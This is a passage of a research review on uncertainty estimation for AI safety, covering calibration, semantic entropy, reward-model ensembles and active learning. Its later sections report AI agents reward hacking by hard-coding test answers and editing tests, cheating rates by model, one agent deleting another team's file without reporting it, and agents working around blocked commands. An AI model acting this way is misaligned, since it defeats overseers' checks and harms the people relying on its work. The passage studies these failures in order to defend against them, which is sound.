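The most ambitious Bayesian proposal in 2026 comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, he proposed basing safety guarantees on Bayesian posteriors. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* that the governments of Canada and Germany had provided CAN$300 million by September 2026. Two years earlier, leaders in Bayesian deep learning had been lamenting the field's neglect.

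LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals. *The Case for Scientist AI* warns that developers train current assistants to please people, which gives the assistants a stake in the consequences of their answers and can lead to flattery or unintended goals. *The Scientist AI* describes the two main parts of the proposed system. One generates hypotheses about the world, and the other estimates the probability of any statement a user asks about.

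*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument. The predictor would be trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, rather than over a network's weights as in 2018. It could be a conventional network with a single setting of its weights, provided its answers came close to the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would give.

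The training data would separate "someone claimed that X" from "X is true". A model trained on a thousand advertisements for a useless medicine should learn that advertisers praise it, not that it works. As a second safeguard, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls consequence invariance, training would never reward the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. If forecasting a bank run would help cause one, the predictor would get no reward for causing it. Separate code that people can audit would carry out any actions, and a guardrail would withhold answers that looked too risky.

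From these conditions, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers. Training would not favour such coordination, and its objective would penalise the false probabilities involved. Honest probabilities would thus make the system more useful and safer. LawZero hopes to use the predictor to monitor other companies' AI agents and block actions that it rates as likely to cause harm.

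The argument is mathematical and depends on its assumptions, as LawZero acknowledges. It covers only the risk that the predictor develops goals of its own, and leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and more capable agents that someone might build around the predictor. In its July 2026 announcement, LawZero proposed experiments to test the assumptions but reported no results. A guardrail also has to judge new and unusual plans accurately, and it would have few similar examples to learn from. An honest predictor could still badly underestimate the danger of such a plan, and approximations to the posterior have been least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs.

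### Verdict

The prediction that posteriors over weights would make advanced AI safer has faded. On small networks, simpler ensembles came close to the near-exact posterior on familiar data and beat it on corrupted images. The full posterior takes too much compute to calculate for large networks, and there is no good evidence that leading developers rely on it or that it has reduced a safety failure. Wilson's argument about ensembles does not change the verdict to "borne out in another form" for language models, because an ensemble of whole models also takes too much compute.

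Nobody has measured whether Laplace methods on adapters or singular learning theory reduce the failures that matter for safety. Scientist AI is also untested, but it is the most worth watching of the three, because a successful trial would revive the hope that a model could report its uncertainty accurately. For now, most practical work toward that goal has shifted from models' weights to their answers.

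## Uncertainty estimation in model outputs

A model's output can provide a confidence estimate without a posterior over the model's weights. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explained why such estimates might make AI safer. People who supervise an AI system have to decide when to trust it and when to override it, and they may defer to it too much if they cannot tell when it is reliable. A system that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong could decline to answer or hand over to a person. A detector that recognises unfamiliar inputs could also warn operators of a hazard, as long as it did not raise so many false alarms that they ignored it.

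The problem claim is that models make mistakes without giving any indication of uncertainty. The method claim is that confidence estimates will catch enough of these mistakes to make a system safer. Researchers first tested both claims on small classifiers, years before users could ask chatbots for confidence estimates.

### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

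ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 45 of them (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. It gives 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 22 (55%) right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The same model could get a perfect ECE of zero by giving 67% confidence to every answer, since it is right 67 times out of 100. That would not help a supervisor find the 33 wrong answers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues warn about this weakness in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Researchers therefore also measure ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

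A model's confidence scores can perfectly rank its right answers above its wrong ones even when the scores are poorly calibrated. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut at Berkeley, gives the example of a model that reports 90% confidence whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong. If the model abstained whenever its confidence was below 85%, it would avoid every mistake. Good ranking is therefore enough for abstaining, provided someone can set the threshold using data similar to what the system will encounter. Calibration matters more when a person has to interpret the number directly, or when the acceptable level of risk changes from one decision to the next.

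### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns its raw score z for each category into a probability:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Exponentials grow quickly, so a modest lead in the scores becomes near certainty. With two categories, a lead of 3 points gives 95% confidence and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained to read handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% when given random noise.

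Their main finding was that the network was usually even more confident about real digits, so a low maximum softmax probability could still signal an unfamiliar input. A random digit got a higher maximum than a random noise image 90% of the time. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the figure was 95% when the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes.

The detector did much worse when the new inputs resembled the old ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, then gave it blog posts. It was more confident about a newspaper word than a blog word only 61% of the time, and its average confidence on the blogs was 93%. People also find such subtle shifts harder to notice, so a detector would be most useful for catching these.

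*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their simple method as still hard to beat five years later.

Ovadia and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, tested whether confidence stays reliable as inputs differ more from the training data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, and corrupted the test images, much as Izmailov and colleagues later did. The methods they compared included temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax. Developers choose T on held-out data, and a T above 1 makes the network less confident. The table gives the ECE on corrupted images. A quarter of the corrupted test sets had an error above the upper quartile.

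| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got less reliable as the corruption got worse. Ensembles held up best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruption but lost much of its advantage on severe corruption. On a dataset of online advertisements, it made calibration on the shifted data worse.

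The results were more worrying for classifiers trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, when the test data mixed those classes with 60 unseen ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right, so a system allowed to act alone at that confidence would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. This considerably weakens the claim about methods, because the argument for safety depends on uncertainty estimates that still work in new situations.

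### Language models judging their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested whether language models could predict their own mistakes. They mainly used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest model (52 billion parameters) gave to the letters closely matched how often each was right, and larger models were generally better calibrated. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, because the models were biased against choosing it.

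For questions without a list of options, the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is called P(True). Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options from existing tests, but they improved when also shown several other answers they had produced to the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

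Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before seeing any particular answer. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers was the training target. The predictor's ranking score was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on programming, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on story completion. Its confidence on tasks other than trivia was often badly calibrated, and usually too low. Training it on a wider range of tasks helped, but it then became overconfident on word problems, which were still left out of training.

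Nobody had trained the base models to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it puts 70% of its probability on one answer, it could predict text better by shifting some of that probability to other answers. Training to predict text tends to find easy improvements like this, so the mismatch should disappear. But the improvement is easy only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

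Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument and tested its predictions on models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first, probably because they could not predict where the reasoning would lead. Models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated either.

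Under reinforcement learning, by contrast, if one answer is right 60% of the time and each right answer earns a point, a model scores highest by giving that answer every time. Its probabilities then no longer reflect how often the answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues found this miscalibration in a model trained with RLHF, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. At that temperature, a gap of 5 between the logits of two options shrinks to 2, and confidence in the leading option falls from 99.3% to 88%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this simple adjustment could not fix.

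Researchers are still working on such repairs. *DiCal* (2026) proposes one that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and cautions that better calibration could make users trust answers that are still wrong.

Plaut and co-workers tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The chat models were poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better. But a chat model's confidence helped to predict which of its answers were right, especially in more capable models. Fine-tuning for chat therefore seems to distort the information about uncertainty without destroying it. A developer could still use a confidence threshold to decide when a model should abstain, but users should not read 90% confidence as a 90% chance of being right.

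### Calibration and general capability

If calibration improved whenever models became more capable, separate work on it would add little to safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by comparing calibration with accuracy across dozens of models. The result depended on the measure. Root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of ECE, had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy in chat models and 15.2% in image classifiers. For the Brier score, which many researchers also use to assess confidence, the correlations were 95.5% and 98.5%.

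The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it did not. It combines calibration with accuracy. A model that always reports 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time has a squared calibration error of 0.10² = 0.01. The rest of its score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, for a total of 0.0575. A model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the perfectly calibrated model looks almost four times worse. A company could make a model more accurate, report a better Brier score and present this as progress on safety.

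Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was, on average, 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models. Among base models, the correlation between calibration error and accuracy was 2.5%. This seems to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models were better calibrated, but they studied models from one family with the same training, while Ren and colleagues compared models from many developers. Differences in training may have hidden the effect of size. Developers can't assume that assistants will become well calibrated as they become more capable, so work on calibration could improve safety in a way that ordinary progress does not.

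### Semantic entropy

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so measuring how much its wording varies would overstate its uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much the meaning varies.

They start by putting the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. Another language model then compares the answers. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The probability of a group, p, is the total probability of its answers or, in a simpler version that works almost as well, the share of answers that fall into it. Finally, they compute the entropy over the groups:

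H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. A system can decline to answer, or look the answer up, when the entropy is above a threshold.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they repeatedly asked a model the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average ranking score of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning, and 0.687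 for a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state. The classifier did worse when the questions differed from its training examples. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage when the questions are new.

The researchers also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 little-known people, which they split into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then generated new answers. If the new answers disagreed with one another or with the original claim, the claim was considered suspect. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true.

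Grouping answers by meaning can produce errors. When a model sometimes gave the full launch date of a television service and sometimes only the year, the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct one. Generating the extra answers also takes several times as much computation per question.

The most serious limitation of semantic entropy is that it misses consistent errors. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the entropy is 0. The same happens if training has taught it to mislead people consistently. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar said that AI's most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". Semantic entropy therefore detects careless factual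 errors well, which were common in the models of 2024, but not the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

### Why models keep guessing

A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, so calibration prevents false statements only if the model can decline to answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents a theoretical argument that models that predict text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions.

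In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that later training does not remove the problem because most tests reward guessing. Typically, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so it should never abstain if the goal is a higher score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that score answers this way, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of software engineering.

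A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and no answer scored zero, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so a model would do best by answering only when it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination. They argue that such tests have little effect while the leaderboards that companies care about still reward guessing.

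Training models to reason does not necessarily help them abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions without a clear answer, such as those with false premises or missing information. Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. This would be expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument if that training rewards only correct final answers.

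### Agents that ask for help

Hobbhahn's objection to Bayesian methods applies to output confidence as well, because measuring a system's uncertainty does not give it the right goals. A misaligned agent might also hide its uncertainty if it expected a person to interfere.

In one of the more developed replies, Plaut argues that many failures happen because a system meets a situation its training did not cover, and that developers can't prepare it for everything. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on an empty counter and later find a vase in the way. Its training is equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or irrelevant, so greater intelligence alone would not enable it to work out which is true. Constant human supervision would be impractical with large numbers of robots. Plaut therefore wants the agent to recognise when it is uncertain, ask for help and act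 cautiously until help arrives.

Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and proposes using caution during training so that the agent stays unsure of its true objective and has a reason to ask. This is a fair answer for an agent whose goals are still forming. It offers much less protection if training has already produced an agent that is confident in a mistaken goal, and the agent's reported confidence would not necessarily reveal that this had happened.

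Plaut and co-workers tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert for the rest of a level and compared rules for when to do so. Sophisticated detectors, including an ensemble, did no better than asking for help at random. Asking when the agent gave a low probability to even its most likely action did better, as did a crude rule that gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step.

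The crude rule worked because an agent pursuing the wrong goal took longer to finish, which gave it more chances to ask. The rule would be far less useful if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm. None of the methods did very well. The results suggest that a detector can recognise unusual images and still miss a change in what the agent should do.

Experiments with language model agents gave better results. Plaut's group gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved tools, and another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 points. Telling them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Among proprietary models, the average gain in safety was 0.64. This is a large improvement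 for a few sentences of instructions, but the experiment did not test a prompt that merely told agents to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain all of it.

Some theoretical work also supports asking for help. An agent that can learn only by trial and error may make a fatal mistake before it learns what to avoid. Plaut and co-workers proved that an agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. Both the number of requests and the total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than the number of steps. If requests grew like the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would make 100 in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

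The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to those it has seen, and that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. The first assumption is hard to meet in CoinRun, for example, where two screens can look almost identical but require different actions.

### Verdict

Large models still give confident false answers, as predicted, and developers are working to stop them. Researchers also expected models to lack information about their own mistakes, but language models often have useful information of this kind. Later training distorts it or does not reward models for using it.

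For factual questions, the method claim has nearly held up, though in a different form. In experiments, semantic entropy identified wrong answers better than simpler measures, and models were more accurate when they declined to answer questions with high semantic entropy. Like the detectors of the 2010s, this approach withholds an answer when confidence is low. But these experiments do not show that leading developers use such methods in their products, so the claim has not passed all three tests.

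The claim that uncertainty estimation methods would aid safety is untested for agents that could cause serious harm. Results from simulated tasks give some reason to think that an option to quit would help, but nobody has shown that confidence estimates prevent serious failures in agents deployed in the real world. A safeguard based on these estimates would detect very little if an agent were confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

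## Uncertainty in reward models as a defence against reward hacking

Uncertainty estimates could also help earlier, while training is still shaping what an agent tries to do. If the reward model in RLHF also estimated the uncertainty of each score, training could steer the agent away from behaviour with high but uncertain scores.

The idea is plausible because reward hacking tends to produce answers unlike any that people have rated, and several reward models trained for the same task should disagree about those answers.

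### The lower-bound rule

The usual way to use this disagreement is to replace the average score with a cautious estimate:

lower bound = mean − β × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the scores that an ensemble's members give to one answer, and β sets the degree of caution. Suppose three reward models score two answers as follows, with β at 1.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
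| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 6.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Training on the mean would favour B, whose mean is higher only because of a single very high score. The lower bound favours A, as it would for any β above about 0.17. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which uses this kind of rule to choose among a model's answers, the penalty has to be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones.

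Some researchers subtract the variance (the square of the standard deviation) instead, or simply use the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −c ln(average of e^(−r/c))

Here r is a member's score. The formula gives the mean score when c is very large and the lowest score when c is very small. At c = 1, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.1. The formula never goes below the lowest score in the ensemble, whereas the lower-bound rule gave B −0.5 even though no member had scored it below 0.5.

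Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Reducing this to 10% would take about 200 members. Two equally doubtful answers can therefore get very different penalties by chance.

### Experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested these rules on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Krueger, a co-author of the 2018 plan, was one of the researchers. Asking people to check every result would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. It chose between pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. In some versions, the researchers flipped 25% of the choices, because human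 raters disagree at about that rate.

Each ensemble normally had five members. They started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, but with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. The researchers then optimised a language model against the ensemble and used the large reward model to check whether its answers had really improved.

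The first experiments used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. N went up to 12,500, so there were many chances to select an answer that the reward models had wrongly scored highly. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty practically eliminated overoptimisation, in which quality falls as the score rises. They also improved final performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. Averaging without a penalty still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

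With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the problem but did not end it until the researchers added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a coefficient times the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made an answer. If an answer has become 100 times more likely, a coefficient of 0.01 subtracts about 0.05 points from its score, and a coefficient of 0.2 subtracts about 0.9. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough for the cautious rules and caused no notable loss of performance, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which also held back real improvement.

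Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed during training on noisy labels. The variance among the reward models grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This is good evidence that the rule worked for the expected reason, at least when another reward model stood in for the human judges.

### Errors that every member shares

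Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human annotations. At each of three model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, the team at Google DeepMind and Google Research pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

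These reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. In one test, either a single reward model or an ensemble selected summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared them with the original model's summaries. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had suspected in 2022 that shared pretraining made ensembles too uniform.

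However, the penalty for disagreement added little. Simple averaging usually performed best or close to it, and the lowest-score rule was generally worse than the alternatives. The cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to have come from averaging out individual errors, which requires no estimate of uncertainty.

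Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the team trained a model to write factually accurate news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

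If three reward models score a padded answer 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9, its lower bound at β = 1 is 5.9. The padded answer beats answer A at any β because the two have the same standard deviation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may err in the same direction. This is a serious problem for the lower-bound rule, which relies on the members disagreeing about unfamiliar answers.

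Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If J members make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent members:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between members, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an ensemble's scores cannot by themselves reveal a shared error. If every member gives an answer 6 points, the answer may deserve 6, or it may deserve 1 and have gained 5 from a shared error. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality, such as an exact check of the answer.

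Taking the reward from models by different developers was not enough to prevent reward hacking in one experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to solve school mathematics problems, with its reward coming from four language models of different families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score from the four models kept rising. The experiment did not penalise disagreement among the four models, so it did not directly test the lower-bound rule.

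### Comparing the estimates

Most studies of uncertain reward models tried only one way of measuring uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich published in February, compared four:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters
- dropout
- a Laplace approximation for the final layer

Each method gave every answer a score with an upper and a lower bound. A method counted as confident about a pair of answers if the two answers' ranges did not overlap. In the example above, A's range is 1.9 to 2.1 and B's is −0.5 to 5.5, so the ensemble would not be confident about which is better. The main measure rewarded confident judgements that were right and penalised those that were wrong.

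The Laplace approximation did best in most settings, a modest success for Bayesian methods, but the ensemble of small networks did better than it on one training dataset. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered most. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model, in this case on about 26 million comparisons. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, so they may have underestimated these methods.

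*RewardUQ* reports diminishing returns from larger models and attributes them to overconfidence. The study deliberately did not use its uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning, where an agent would actively search for errors. It is therefore a useful guide to building a reward model that estimates its uncertainty, but it does not show how much reward hacking such a model would prevent.

### When the reward is an automatic test

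Developers now train language models on many tasks, such as programming, where a program checks the result and there is no learned reward model. Suppose a model earns one point for writing a function that sorts lists and passes three tests. It would get the same point for a proper sorting function as for code that recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers.

The lower-bound rule cannot separate the two programs. Running the tests five times gives the same result each time, so the standard deviation is zero and the lower bound is one point for both, even though the score does not measure what the developers wanted.

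Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to store the expected answers or edit the test files. Additional hidden tests improved detection only minimally, but a language model that reviewed the agents' work was highly effective at detecting clear cases. Members of an ensemble of such reviewers could disagree, but they could still share blind spots.

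Agents need little encouragement to cheat on automatic tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The figures in the table below for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

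| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one run Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

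Small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating a great deal, although the scores do not show how the best ones did it.

Cheating rates also depend on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because some cheating escapes detection.

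### What developers do instead

There is no good evidence that leading developers train their models on a lower bound. Published methods are mostly simpler. A penalty for drifting from the original model is a standard part of RLHF, and it limits how far an agent can exploit any error. But it may have side effects. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models hacked their rewards more during later online training if earlier training had kept them closer to the original model.

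Some developers also collect new human judgements during training and use them to update the reward model, as the 2018 plan recommended under the name "online feedback". This addresses shared errors more directly than an ensemble does, because people can mark down padded answers that every reward model scores highly. Coste and colleagues did not update their reward models this way, and left open whether ensembles would still help if they had.

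Anthropic has used disagreement between reward models as a warning sign of reward hacking. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, researchers there trained two reward models on separate data in 2022, then used one to train an assistant and the other to measure the results. The gap between their scores widened as the assistant moved away from its starting point. But both reward models had the same pretraining, so the gap may have understated the problem.

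For automatic tests, developers have to fix the tasks themselves. NIST, the American standards agency, writes that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions. Closing loopholes one at a time can be frustrating. MIRI describes how the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and agents then tried other commands that would get around the block.

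### Verdict

The prediction that reward hacking would be a problem has held up. Large models exploit errors in their rewards much as people feared in 2018, and developers work hard to stop them.

The claim that uncertainty in the reward model would be a good defence has weakened. Penalising disagreement between reward models worked well in one set of small experiments, but with human data it was little better than averaging, and it missed the errors they all shared. It also does nothing about flawed automatic tests. A successful trial on a large model, with judges whose errors were largely independent, could revive the claim for learned rewards. Leike and colleagues did not list reward hacking among the problems that uncertainty estimates would address, and so far that omission looks justified.

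## Active learning

Developers can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide what to ask people. When the models in an ensemble disagree about which of two answers is better, the lower-bound rule steers the agent away from the doubtful answer. Active learning instead sends the pair to a person, whose choice helps settle the disagreement. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists active learning first among the benefits of better uncertainty estimates.

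The argument for active learning starts from the time that human judgement takes. A game-playing agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can rate all of it. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that comparing 100,000 pairs of summaries at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Rushing the comparisons also lowers their quality. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers blamed hurried raters, who used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If a reward model could learn as much from a tenth of the questions, raters could spend ten times as long on each one.

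### Choosing the most informative question

The obvious rule is to ask about the pair for which the reward model is closest to 50%. The trouble is that a prediction of 50% may mean only that people are evenly divided, and then one more person's opinion teaches the model very little. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule that separates the two cases, which they named Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

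gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is the same entropy as in semantic entropy, but measured in bits instead of nats. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit when the prediction is 0.5 and 0 bits when the prediction is 0 or 1. The first term of the gain measures total uncertainty. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right, so subtracting it leaves the epistemic part. The table applies the rule to two models that predict how likely a person is to prefer the first of two answers.

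| Pair of answers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
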